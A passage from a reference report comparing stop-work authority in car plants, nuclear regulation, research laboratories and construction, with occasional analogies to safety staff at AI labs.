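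A needless pull takes less time than an average one, because the leader walks over, finds nothing wrong and pulls the cord again. Suppose, again for illustration, that this visit uses one minute of labor and that a defect that slips through takes an extra hour to repair after assembly. Under the formula given earlier, *C* / (*C* + *H*), the worker should pull whenever the chance of a defect is above about 1 in 61. This low threshold shows why Toyota can encourage workers to pull on a mere suspicion, and Toyota has reduced missed stops mainly by making false ones very quick to resolve.

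The cord works only if somebody is free to come when a worker pulls it. Liker and Meier advise companies not to install it until the work is fairly stable and they have enough team leaders to respond. Otherwise the leaders get more calls than they can answer. Graban has seen hospitals set up a "stop the line" system for patient safety and then route the calls to an email inbox, or to a phone line that sometimes goes to voicemail.

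Even a company in the Toyota group can run short of team leaders. Graban's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (Lean Blog, 2026) quotes a 2019 review by an employee of Hino Motors, a truck maker that Toyota then controlled. The employee wrote that team leaders at the company's West Virginia plant were usually covering a station themselves. This is one anonymous review, but any employer could be tempted to save money this way, because team leaders seem idle when nobody needs them.

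### NUMMI

GM ran the Fremont, California plant alone until it closed in 1982. At that point, absenteeism was about 25%, workers had more than 700 unresolved grievances, and quality was among the worst in the company. GM had a firm rule against stopping the line. Managers assumed that workers who could stop it would do so constantly, to get a break or play cards.

NUMMI began production there in 1984, with Toyota running operations. John Shook, whom Toyota hired to help train the American employees, recalls in *How to Change a Culture* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that GM colleagues questioned whether it was wise to give these workers the right to stop the line. Toyota replied that workers would have an "obligation" to stop it. The offshore oil rule also makes stopping work a duty, but a worker on a drilling rig may not have someone ready to help within a minute.

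The constant breaks that GM feared did not happen. Within two years NUMMI was the most productive car assembly plant in the United States, and absenteeism averaged 2.5%. At least in this plant, workers with a poor reputation used their right to stop the line about 100 times a day and still built cars efficiently.

The cord's contribution to the improvement is harder to determine. Shook considers the cord the best example of how NUMMI changed its culture, and writes that the plant succeeded with exactly the same workers. Adler's figures don't quite support the claim about the workers. GM had laid off 5,700 people when the old plant closed, and NUMMI hired about 2,200 hourly workers over 20 months, about 85% of them from the old workforce. NUMMI therefore hired only about a third of the laid-off workers, and every applicant had to pass a three-day assessment.

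Much else changed at NUMMI too. The company promised not to lay anyone off unless severe economic conditions threatened its survival. When sales fell in 1987 and 1988, it kept the promise and gave surplus workers training or other tasks. A worker who trusts that promise has less reason to fear that lost production will lead to layoffs. NUMMI also sent its first 450 team and group leaders to a Toyota plant in Japan for three weeks of training. Adler acknowledges that a single case cannot prove a theory, and the cord could easily have failed without these other policies.

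Even at NUMMI, some people felt pressure not to pull the cord. Bob Silva, a team leader from a dissident group in the union, told Adler that group leaders, the lowest level of management, would run over and pull the cord again to keep the line going, sometimes without staying to find out what was wrong. Silva guessed that senior managers were tracking who caused the lost time and pressuring the group leaders. Adler concluded from later interviews that the problem had been temporary.

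Silva's complaint reveals a weakness in the design. The second pull lets the line continue once the problem is solved, but a supervisor can also use it to override a worker, who has no separate way to keep the line stopped.

It also makes pull counts harder to use as a measure of quality. Convis said that NUMMI could measure its progress by the gradual fall in pulls and lost time. But pulls also fall if workers give up on the cord, so a manager who sees only the total can mistake the drop for improvement. A plant would need to compare the pull count with the defects that inspectors find later. If both are falling, quality is probably improving, but fewer pulls and more late defects suggest that workers are letting problems through.

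### Other General Motors plants and Ford

GM tried and failed to bring NUMMI's methods to its plant in Van Nuys, California, according to Lean Blog's *NPR Story on the End of the Line at NUMMI* (2010). Larry Spiegel, a GM manager who had learned the system at NUMMI, helped with the launch. Lean Blog (2015) recounts that the Van Nuys workers did not get the trips to Japan, and that Spiegel found too many people were convinced they didn't need to change. The Fremont workers, by contrast, had already seen their plant close.

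Spiegel had more success at GM's engine plant in Livonia, Michigan, where Graban worked as a young engineer in the mid-1990s. Lean Blog recounts that before Spiegel arrived, a machining worker told Graban that managers had said to keep the line running when the worker wanted to stop it for quality checks. Spiegel told workers they would no longer be blamed, and within a few years the plant rose from among the worst to the top quarter. Graban saw this improvement himself, but he thinks such gains tend to fade when the manager behind them leaves.

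In 1995 Shook watched a worker at a Big Three American carmaker's plant near Detroit fit the wrong part to a car. The worker noticed the mistake after the car had moved on. He had no cord to pull and no team leader nearby. A red button about 30 paces away would have stopped the entire line immediately and brought a supervisor, who probably would not have been pleased. The worker did nothing. He technically had more power than a Toyota worker, but a button that immediately stopped the whole line was much less suitable for reporting one wrong part.

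Ford installed cords at its new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, and created team leaders to respond to pulls, but workers pulled the cord only about twice a week. Schifferes attributed the low use to generations of mistrust between workers and managers.

| Plant | Reported pulls | Pulls in a five-day week | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUMMI, final assembly line | About 100 a day | About 500 | Adler |
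| Toyota, Georgetown | 2,000 a week | 2,000 | Schifferes |
| Toyota, Georgetown (virtual tour) | 5,000 a day | 25,000 | Toyota, via Gemba Academy |
| Ford, Dearborn | 2 a week | 2 | Schifferes |

The higher Georgetown figure is more than twelve times the lower one. It comes from the plant's virtual tour, as summarized by Gemba Academy, a training company, and works out to 2.5 pulls for each of the 2,000 vehicles built in a day. The two figures may cover different years or different parts of the plant. Neither is suitable as a precise benchmark, but even the lower one is a thousand times Ford's rate, and a difference in the number of problems at the plants is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

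Liker gave Graban a more specific explanation than mistrust. Ford had worked with former Toyota employees for a couple of years to set up the team leader system at Dearborn. Its finance department then compared the plant with a similar one that had no team leaders, and said it might eliminate the role unless the leaders proved their value. The role later disappeared. Liker thinks the system would have worked with more time, though he admits he cannot prove it.

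The finance department's question was reasonable, but the comparison was likely to favor the plant without team leaders. Team leaders' wages appear in the accounts every month, but the savings from defects they prevent or catch early do not. Late repairs can be very expensive. In 2024 Carlos Tavares, then chief executive of the carmaker Stellantis, told analysts that too many of its American vehicles needed rework, and that clearing a large enough backlog could mean stopping the main plant.

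Graban recently read about 60 anonymous employee reviews of three other Ford plants, most of them from the last two years, and found that several workers described pressure to keep the line running. Graban notes that the sample is small and unsystematic, and cannot establish how the plants operate. The low pull rate at Dearborn is much better evidence, though it dates from 2007. Workers may also avoid pulling the cord because it draws attention to them personally, while someone else bears the consequences of a missed defect.

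### What the cord can catch

The andon cord suits problems that are frequent, visible and easy to fix. A worker repeats the same job about once a minute and knows exactly what it should look like, so a crooked fitting stands out. The team leader can usually see the problem too, and both find out within a minute or so whether the worker was right. Over thousands of pulls, they get a lot of practice judging which problems justify pulling the cord.

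Some of these problems, such as a loose seatbelt, affect safety, but Toyota built the system mainly to control quality. The labor writer Mike Parker, excerpted in Labor Notes' *'This American Life' on Auto Workers* (2015), argued that "quality" in Toyota's system does not mean a better or safer car for the customer. That is a little harsh, since a correctly fitted seatbelt is safer than a loose one. But workers mostly use the cord to report differences between the car and its design, so a worker who follows a dangerous design exactly has no abnormality to report.

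Toyota had this kind of trouble in 2009 and 2010, when floor mats that could trap the accelerator and pedals that could stick led to a safety crisis. Quality Digest's *The Invisible Andon Cord* (2014) treats the crisis as a question of responsibility before production. It recounts an emergency call in August 2009 from a Lexus traveling at more than 100 miles per hour with a stuck accelerator. Everyone in the car died. Someone fitting the right mat in the right place would have had little reason to pull a cord. At NUMMI, the line never shut down after the recall, according to PBS's *California Braces as NUMMI Auto Plant Nears Closing*, although the plant made a few changes to how it built the Corolla.

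The number of pulls is very weak evidence of how a plant would handle a rare disaster. At 2,000 pulls a week, Georgetown's workers would make about 100,000 a year. If one in a million concerned a danger that could kill many people, the plant would face such a case about once a decade. An excellent record on screws and trim could still give no indication of what people would do when the evidence was unclear and a halt might last a month.

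Frequent small stops may plausibly build a habit, so that workers also speak up when it matters most, and a plant where nobody dares to report a crooked screw is unlikely to do well in a crisis. But employees at the Richmond refinery who had stopped smaller jobs did not stop the work on the leaking pipe.

### The warnings at Boeing's 737 factory

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, asked the head of the 737 program to shut down the production line. Pierson described the request to a House of Representatives committee in December 2019. Boeing was increasing production to 52 aircraft a month. Parts were arriving late, mechanics were doing jobs out of order, and many were exhausted from overtime. Pierson feared they would make dangerous mistakes, and wrote that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing airplane.

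He raised the matter again in person that summer and said that the military would have stopped work over less serious problems. The program head did not stop the line and, by Pierson's account, answered that the military was not a profit-making organization.

Pierson was far more senior than anyone who pulls an andon cord, yet he could only recommend a halt. His evidence was several trends that together suggested the factory was becoming unsafe, rather than a single bad part he could show a colleague. Nobody could have fixed those problems in a minute, and a pause long enough to help would have delayed deliveries to airlines.

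Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The connection between the crashes and Boeing's refusal to halt production is uncertain. Investigators traced the crashes mainly to flight-control software that could act on a faulty reading from a single sensor. Pierson has argued that they paid too little attention to whether factory problems contributed to the sensor faults, while Boeing has denied any link. A halt in 2018 might have let the mechanics rest and catch up, but it probably would not have led anyone to find the software problem. Boeing suspended production of the MAX in January 2020, ten months after regulators had grounded it, with hundreds of finished aircraft in storage.

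## Nuclear plants and research laboratories: operators and independent inspectors

An operator in the control room of an American nuclear plant can shut the reactor down without asking anyone, despite being much more junior than Ed Pierson, the senior manager who could only ask Boeing to halt production. A large reactor might generate 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, so at an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, the plant would lose about $960,000 for each day it stayed off.

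Automatic equipment and quality-assurance staff back up the operator. The equipment shuts the reactor down when measurements cross fixed limits, and the staff check the work the operator depends on. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, sets rules for all three. It also monitors whether employees are afraid to object.

### Automatic trips

A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms in a chain reaction. Control rods absorb the particles that keep the reaction going, and a "trip" inserts all the rods within seconds. In the most common American design, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. Cutting the current drops them into the core, so a power failure also stops the reaction.

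Many plants measure each important quantity, such as pressure, with four separate channels and trip the reactor if any two signal danger. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing a real danger. If the channels fail independently, the chance of a false trip is about 6 in 10,000. A missed trip requires at least three channels to fail together, and the chance of that is about 4 in a million. This design therefore reduces both false and missed stops, though real channels can share a fault, such as one caused by a maintenance crew's mistake.

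The NRC's general design criteria call for redundancy of this kind, but they are incomplete. Their introduction, as reproduced by the regulations website CustomsMobile, lists safety matters that applicants must still consider even though suitable requirements for them don't yet exist.

A reactor can still be dangerous after a trip. Radioactive material in the fuel gives off about 6% of the reactor's full heat output just afterward, so pumps must keep cooling it. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors tripped automatically when the earthquake struck, but three of them melted down after the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling.

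### The operator's authority to shut down

On February 25, 1983, a reactor at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to shut down automatically. The protection system sent the signal, but neither of the two circuit breakers opened to cut the current. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators discovered that the breakers had also failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had shut the reactor down manually at almost the same moment, and the plant had restarted with the fault still there.

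The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has told plants to analyze every unplanned shutdown and establish that restarting is safe. A single operator can stop a reactor on their own judgment, but restarting it requires a review. If the NRC ordered the shutdown, the plant also needs the agency's consent to restart.

Federal rules allow only licensed people to handle a reactor's controls, and a licensed senior operator must direct their work. ANSI N18.7, a 1976 industry standard endorsed by the NRC, gives operators the authority to shut down the reactor when they judge that its safety is in jeopardy. They must also act when a reading passes a trip limit and the automatic system does not respond. In an emergency, a senior operator may approve a departure from the plant's license if the public needs immediate protection.

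The license matters partly because it belongs to the individual. An operator who gives in to a manager's pressure has to answer to the NRC as well as the employer, and can tell the manager so. Operators also rehearse shutdowns on simulators, so using the authority is a normal part of the job. The employees who wanted to shut down the Richmond refinery had neither a personal license nor this kind of practice.

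Plants also have shutdown criteria fixed in advance. For example, their licenses limit how long a reactor may run with a backup generator out of service.

### Inspectors who are independent of cost and schedule

Operators in the control room cannot see a bad weld inside a pipe or a mistake in a calculation. Quality-assurance staff look for such problems by checking, auditing and inspecting work that affects safety. Their role is based on Criterion I of Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations.

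According to the text on CustomsMobile, which the site last checked in August 2026, quality-assurance staff must have enough authority and organizational freedom to identify problems, "initiate, recommend, or provide solutions", and verify that others carry them out. These staff must report to a high enough level of management to secure that freedom, including "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". NRC training slides from 2009 quote the same wording.

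Inspectors' power to stop work comes from each company's own quality program and from provisions other than Criterion I, which does not explicitly grant it. Criterion X, for example, lets a company set "hold points", stages at which work may not continue until a designated representative has inspected it or agreed that it can go on. The inspector therefore doesn't have to interrupt anyone to stop work at these points.

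The word "sufficient" is also open to interpretation. The inspectors still work for the company that wants to finish the job, and they share a boss at some level with the people they inspect. Criterion I is meant to put that boss high enough that a construction manager who is behind schedule cannot overrule an inspector.

AI safety staff are more like these inspectors than like rig workers. A rig worker usually stops a job nearby, often to protect the people doing it. An inspector examines test results and records for a danger that may not appear for years and would mostly hurt people outside the plant. AI safety staff likewise read evaluation results and logs, and the people a dangerous model might harm are mostly outside the lab. Both groups judge their colleagues' work, and a serious finding delays something those colleagues are eager to finish.

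A nuclear inspector can usually compare a weld with a drawing and a published code, but AI evaluators often have to work out what should count as a failure while running the test, so their findings are easier to dispute. Independence would protect evaluators from managers who dislike their findings, but they would still lack a standard to cite.

To copy Appendix B, AI labs would also have to divide their safety staff, who both build safeguards and assess risks. Criterion X requires that someone other than the person who did the work inspect it. A person who spent six months on a safeguard is a poor choice to judge whether it is good enough. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a similar division for a government AI project, with the team that estimates risks separate from the teams that manage them.

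### How the NRC looks for fear

Authority does little good if operators and inspectors are afraid to use it. The NRC therefore expects every plant to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise safety concerns with their managers and the NRC without fear of retaliation. This expectation comes from policy statements and guidance, which are not binding as regulations are. Retaliation itself is illegal, and nuclear workers have statutory remedies against it.

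If NRC staff conclude that employees in part of a plant no longer feel free to speak up, they can send the company a public "chilled work environment" letter. The staff don't have to show that anyone suffered retaliation or that the plant broke a safety rule. They rely on interviews, inspections and workers' confidential allegations. A company can dispute a single allegation more easily than it can explain why many employees gave inspectors similar answers.

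### Watts Bar, 2015 to 2016

Watts Bar is a two-reactor plant in Tennessee owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation. In late 2015 the NRC began to review whether people in the plant's operations department, which includes the control-room operators, felt able to raise safety issues. On January 4, 2016, TVA's inspector general received a complaint of a chilled or hostile environment in the same department. The inspector general's office investigated and passed information to the NRC, according to TVA OIG's *Request for Final Action* (2017).

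The NRC set out its conclusions in *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns*, a letter it sent to TVA's chief nuclear officer on March 23, 2016. Operators feared retaliation and did not believe managers were dealing with their concerns. The agency had also found signs of "undue influence and direction of licensed operators from sources external to the control room", and this had affected how the plant ran. It worried that managers were undermining the senior operators' responsibility for directing the work.

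These operators had some of the strongest halt rights in any American industry. They held personal licenses, and the law specified who was in charge of the controls. Managers could still weaken that authority without formally overruling anyone, by making their wishes known to people who feared them.

The NRC had not identified any serious safety violation or significant plant safety issue at Watts Bar. It acted before any accident, based only on the state of the work environment. This is unusual among the cases in this reference, since the refinery and offshore rules followed disasters. It also means nobody can show that the letter prevented an accident.

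TVA had several internal channels that should have revealed the problem, including a corrective action program, which records faults and tracks repairs, and an Employee Concerns Program for workers who don't want to go to their supervisors. The NRC found that both had given managers opportunities to notice changes in the work environment, but managers had not fully acknowledged or acted on the information. An earlier NRC order about similar problems at TVA's three nuclear stations was also still in force.

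The NRC gave TVA 30 days to submit a plan and asked it to promptly tell the workforce about the letter. The NRC also required an in-depth assessment by people independent of the operations department. TVA had to explain how well the earlier order had worked, whether other departments had the same trouble, and how it would measure any improvement. TVA's *Response to NRC Letter Concerning a Chilled Work Environment* (2016) is dated April 22, the thirtieth day.

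In September 2016 NRC inspectors completed the first part of a follow-up inspection. By April 2017 the NRC had concluded, from the samples it reviewed, that the plant's handling of problems, use of experience from elsewhere and self-assessments adequately supported nuclear safety. But a plant can handle reported problems properly even when workers don't put their most awkward concerns in writing.

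The problem probably extended beyond operations. In *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the nuclear industry, cites 2016 surveys in which only 36% of workers in the maintenance department felt free to report problems and concerns. The group also quotes a finding that the Employee Concerns Program had written the executive summary of a report that was supposed to come from independent investigators. At Sequoyah, another TVA plant, operators generally told interviewers that they felt free to speak, so TVA's ownership alone does not explain the trouble at Watts Bar.

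The TVA OIG also reviewed the work environment in Nuclear Oversight, TVA's internal inspection group. This was sensible, because when operators are afraid to speak up, inspectors cannot make up for it if they fear reprisal too.

Recovery was slow. After mediation in June 2017, the NRC issued a second order in which TVA agreed to extensive corrective actions, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held Re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*. The agency held public meetings on TVA's progress in November 2017 and October 2018, the latter more than two and a half years after the letter. Although a regulator can apparently detect fear among workers within a few months, it cannot end that fear by issuing an order.

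### Davis-Besse, 2002

At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, cooling water containing boric acid was leaking through a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel, but nothing in the control room indicated that operators should shut down. After other plants found cracked nozzles, the NRC in 2001 asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency instead settled on a shutdown date of February 16.

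In March, workers found that the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the reactor's pressurized cooling water.

Evidence of the corrosion had existed for years. Rust particles kept clogging the filters of a radiation monitor, and photographs from 2000 showed rust-colored deposits on the lid. Neither the quality-assurance staff, whose job is to take such evidence seriously, nor the NRC's own inspectors connected it to the corrosion in time.

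The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had let the plant keep running largely to limit FirstEnergy's financial losses. The NRC's chairman disputed this. If the inspector general was right, the regulator lacked the independence from cost and schedule that Appendix B requires of a plant's inspectors. The plant stayed shut for two years, and the NRC examined its work environment before allowing it to restart.

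### Disagreement inside the regulator

NRC employees can also object formally to their own agency's decisions. Under the non-concurrence process, anyone reviewing a draft document can decline to sign it and explain why. Ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed a draft inspection report on the Oconee plant in South Carolina, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC*, and any of them could have declined to sign.

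Once the agency has taken a position, an employee can file a differing professional opinion. A panel of at least three people studies the issue and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The objector may nominate one panel member. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* points out that the minimum of three prevents the objector's sympathizers from forming a majority.

That criticism is only partly fair. A panel with a majority of sympathizers would not be impartial either, and a nominee can at least make sure the others understand the argument. The senior manager's role is a bigger weakness. In the case the group describes, NRC staff objected after the agency let a plant run for 21 days, and then up to 62, with only one emergency diesel generator available. The senior manager who decided on their objection was the head of the NRC's reactor office, which handles such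 requests from plants.

NRC staff have not always felt safe filing objections. According to a 2000 audit by the NRC OIG, assessments in 1987, 1989 and 1994 all found that employees feared reprisals and thought that filing an objection would reflect badly on them. The NRC tells nuclear plants to keep their own employees free of such fear. The process is also not a halt right, because an objection entitles staff to an answer but does not suspend the decision.

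In March 2026 the NRC sharply shortened the time for answering. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) gives the new targets:

| Process | Earlier timing | Target since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 business days on average | 11 to 15 business days |
| Differing professional opinion | Goal of 135 business days, sometimes missed | 11 to 21 business days |

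A new screening tool ranks each objection by its importance to safety, and the staff assigned to an objection work on nothing else until they finish. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said that many past objections were not very significant for safety. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 business days.

A quick answer can help an objector, since one that takes six months may come too late to change anything. But both trials were non-concurrences, so they provide little evidence on whether a panel can settle a hard technical dispute within 21 business days. The efficiency argument is also modest, because employees use the two processes about ten times a year or fewer, while the NRC makes thousands of decisions.

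### Changes to nuclear oversight in 2025 and 2026

The new deadlines are part of a wider overhaul. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the NRC to work more efficiently, and President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, went further. According to an NRC document, the order states that the NRC's mission includes facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety, and requires the agency to consider nuclear power's economic and national security benefits. Regulators normally consider benefits, but Davis-Besse gives reason to ask how an official will treat a costly shutdown when the evidence of danger is incomplete.

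On March 25, 2026, the Commission approved a revised inspection program and new criteria for deciding which findings are "more than minor" (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). An NRC employee had filed a non-concurrence about those criteria. The objection did not stop the change, but the public NRC staff paper records that staff considered it.

The NRC expects to document fewer findings of very low safety significance, and it will inspect remotely where reviewing documents and interviewing staff is enough. It confirmed in a press release that each operating plant will still have at least two resident inspectors, who are NRC employees stationed there permanently. Inspectors may well spend their time better if they write up fewer trivial faults. The risk is that they will miss a pattern in minor findings, such as the one formed by the clogged filters at Davis-Besse.

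A proposal of July 1, 2026 would affect quality-assurance staff more directly. It would create Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B, with requirements that are stricter or looser depending on how much the equipment matters to safety. According to Balch's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026), a law firm's summary, the proposal would also relax or remove NRC oversight of suppliers on the same basis.

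Supporters can reasonably argue that inspectors should concentrate on the equipment that matters most. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports concerns about how the older appendix fits modern practice. Neither that article nor Balch's summary lists any change to the inspectors' independence. But even a fully independent inspector has less influence if fewer things require inspection.

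The public comment period closed on August 31. In late October the NRC finalized a separate rule on the use of government test data. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described that rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order. Appendix T was therefore still a proposal at that point, and the wording of Criterion I remained in force.

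In September 2026 two senior Democrats on the congressional appropriations committees, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked the NRC for every non-concurrence and differing opinion its staff had filed about the reforms, along with managers' responses. In their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, they count 27 rulemakings under the order. So formal objections may have some value even when managers reject them, because outsiders can use them to see which decisions to examine.

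### Research laboratories

Nuclear plants repeat the same operations for decades, so their owners can write detailed procedures and license people to follow them. Research laboratories are more like AI labs in that they often do things for the first time, but the halt rights they grant mainly protect people on the site.

The US Department of Energy owns most of the national laboratories and hires contractors to run them. Its worker safety rule, section 851.20 of Title 10 of the federal regulations, gives contractors' employees the right to decline a task if they reasonably believe that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury and that there is no time to use the normal reporting channels. They also have the right to stop work when they discover that employees face imminently dangerous conditions "or other serious hazards".

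The wording lets workers stop work on broader grounds than they can refuse it, even though stopping affects more people. To balance this, the rule requires them to use the stop-work power justifiably and responsibly, under the laboratory's approved procedures. That condition discourages frivolous stops, but a manager could also use it against someone who stopped an experiment in good faith and was wrong.

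The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory for measurement science, has a more detailed procedure in *Stop Work* (2024). Staff must stop their own activity if they believe in good faith that it puts them in imminent danger and they cannot remove the danger at once. They tell coworkers on the same activity to stop, and they mark off the area and notify the line manager.

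NIST defines imminent danger as one that could reasonably cause death or serious harm immediately, or before normal procedures could eliminate it. A danger that would take a week to develop could therefore qualify if normal procedures would take two weeks to eliminate it. The offshore oil rule leaves unclear whether such a danger counts as imminent.

The line manager decides whether work may resume. If the concern is valid, the activity needs a new or revised hazard review and fresh authorization. A manager who finds no imminent danger must explain why to the affected staff before directing them to restart. Anyone who still disagrees can ask the chief safety officer for an inspection. Workers on American offshore facilities have no comparable right to an explanation.

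NIST staff have less power to stop activities separate from their own. Until 2024, NIST told them to urge others to stop, and it now tells them to "instruct" others to stop. The directive leaves it unclear whether that instruction is binding. It requires all staff to comply when a coworker tells them to stop, but another part still says that staff should "recommend" a stop. If people carry on regardless, the procedure is for the objector to report the matter to the chief safety officer.

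NIST's safety office has a separate power that is closer to what AI safety staff might want. Its inspectors must issue an oral stop-work order whenever they find an imminent danger, unless someone has already removed the danger and put adequate controls in place. The chief safety officer then lifts the order or replaces it with a written one, which must describe the activities it covers and what the research unit has to do before the officer will consider lifting it. The line manager can end a stop that a worker started, but not one that the safety office ordered.

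The *Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment (DUNE) Far Detector Technical Design Report* (Abi, Acciarri and colleagues, 2020) goes further by requiring two named officials to agree before stopped work resumes. DUNE will send a beam of neutrinos, which pass through rock almost unhindered, from Illinois to detectors about a mile underground in South Dakota. The detectors hold thousands of tons of liquid argon, which could suffocate people underground if it leaked and evaporated.

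Suppose, for illustration, that each official would wrongly approve 10% of unsafe restarts and wrongly refuse 10% of safe ones. If they judge independently, requiring both to approve reduces the share of unsafe restarts approved from 10% to 1%, but raises the share of safe restarts blocked from 10% to 19%. This trade-off is worthwhile where an accident would do far more harm than a delay. The benefit shrinks if the two officials rely on the same briefing or answer to the same director who is impatient to restart, because they then tend to make the same mistakes.

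## Construction: stopping work across several employers

One company usually runs a nuclear plant or a national laboratory, but a building site may have a client, a main contractor and dozens of subcontractors. Their crews share scaffolds and work beneath each other's loads, so the person who sees a danger often works for a different company from the person causing it.

Suppose an electrician notices roofers stacking tiles beside an unguarded edge. The electrician's employer may let all its staff stop unsafe work, but the roofers work for another firm, which never agreed to that policy. The electrician can leave the area, but to stop the roofers, he or she has to persuade them, find their foreman, or go to the main contractor, whose contracts cover both firms. An outside company that tests a model for an AI lab is in a similar position, because it can report a danger but has no authority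 over the lab's staff.

Pay differences make it harder to stop work across several employers. Some building workers are paid by output, so they lose wages when work stops. If six roofers each make $50 an hour this way, a two-hour stop costs them $600 in total. An electrician on an hourly wage who called the stop might lose nothing, and the roofers would have some reason to resent a stranger for stopping them if there was no hazard. Many workers are also on the site for only a few weeks and hope the main contractor will want them on the next job, so they may be reluctant to stop work.

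### Company policies on building sites

American law does not require construction firms to grant stop-work authority, but many do. A column published by IRMI, which provides guidance on insurance and risk management, quotes several of their policies. Two describe the same sequence: stop, notify, correct and resume. Neither passage specifies who decides that the hazard is gone. This omission matters more on a site with several employers, because two firms may disagree about whether work is safe to resume.

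The columnist lists reasons a worker might not use stop-work authority. The person at risk may work for another company, or be doing a job the observer knows little about. An electrician may not know whether roofers have another way of protecting themselves from a fall, and would look foolish for stopping the work if they did. When several firms are on site, everyone can also assume that someone else is responsible for the hazard.

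One safety manager told the columnist that such a policy was a key reason for his construction company's improved safety record. He had introduced it about ten years earlier and could not recall anyone ever stopping work, but workers had told him about conversations with colleagues over safety. Those conversations may have solved problems before anyone needed to stop work, or workers may have been reluctant to do more than talk to colleagues. The manager had suggested several other changes to the safety program at the same time, so it is hard to tell from the company's record how much this one helped.

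### The client's power to stop the work

The client is at the top of the chain of contracts, so it can halt every firm below it. The US government writes this power into its construction contracts through a standard accident prevention clause. According to the US Forest Service's *Contract Language*, which reproduces part of the clause, contractors on military projects must also follow the US Army Corps of Engineers' safety manual, EM 385-1-1. EHS Today's *EM 385* (2003) notes that the manual goes beyond ordinary workplace safety rules in some respects, such as requiring a written accident prevention plan for the specific site and a hazard analysis for each activity.

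The official who administers the contract, called the contracting officer, enforces these requirements in stages:

1. The officer learns that the contractor is breaking a safety requirement, or that a condition seriously or imminently endangers the public or government personnel.
2. The officer tells the contractor orally, confirms it in writing and asks for an immediate correction. Telling the contractor's representative on the site is enough.
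3. If the contractor does not act promptly, the officer may order all or part of the work to stop.
4. The order remains in force until the contractor has corrected the problem satisfactorily.

The clause's description of a dangerous condition does not mention the contractor's own workers. The clause protects them through its other ground for action, a breach of the manual, since leaving them in danger will usually break one of the manual's requirements. That ground does not require imminent danger, so an officer can act over a missing plan or a badly built scaffold before anyone is close to being hurt.

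The contractor pays for the lost time, because under the clause a stop order does not entitle it to a higher price or a later deadline. If an order idles 40 workers who cost $60 an hour each, an eight-hour day costs $19,200, before any penalty for finishing late. This gives the contractor a strong reason to fix the hazard at the first warning, but it also gives managers a reason to discourage people from reporting hazards to the officer. The clause requires the contractor to put the same terms into its subcontracts, so subcontractors have both incentives too.

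A different federal clause compensates contractors when the government, for its own reasons, suspends work for an unreasonably long time. A contractor who thinks a safety stop was unjustified therefore has a financial reason to dispute it.

The clause suits a persistent hazard much better than a load about to fall, because the stop comes after a warning. It also gives no power to the electrician, who would have to alert the officer directly or through the main contractor. The main contractor has its own reason to listen, because the federal workplace safety agency can penalize a company that controls a site for failing to take reasonable care over hazards its subcontractors created.

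### The Swedish safety representative

Sweden gives the power to stop work to a safety representative chosen in advance by the local union or the workers. Any workplace with at least five regular workers must have one. The local union with a collective agreement almost always appoints the representative, normally for three years, and the workers choose one themselves only if there is no such union. This description comes from *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), a report by Arbetsmiljöverket, Sweden's workplace safety regulator, on how to recruit more representatives.

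Chapter 6, section 7 of the Work Environment Act lets a representative halt work that poses an immediate and serious danger to workers' life or health. The representative must first ask the employer to correct the problem, and may stop the work only if the employer does not do so at once. The threshold is lower for people working alone, and a representative may halt their work whenever safety requires it. A representative may also halt work that violates a ban the regulator has already imposed.

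The stop lasts until the regulator takes a position, unless the employer accepts that there was a danger and fixes the problem. An employer that disagrees cannot order everyone back to work. It has to contact the regulator, which decides whether the work stays stopped, as Arbetsmiljöverket explains in its annual report for 2025.

Restart authority in a dispute therefore lies outside the company, which is close to what the Chemical Safety Board recommended for California's refineries.

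A representative who makes a false stop is not liable for the resulting loss, such as a half-finished concrete pour ruined by the halt. Without this exemption, few workers could risk stopping work on a large project, where an hour's delay may cost more than they earn in a year.

Representatives have to explain why they stopped work. Pappers, the paper workers' union, provides a form for this, *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024). Representatives use it to describe the danger, what might happen if the work continued, and any remedy they propose. They also record whether they contacted management first, and what management's position was and why. This gives the regulator a written account, so it doesn't have to rely only on conflicting memories.

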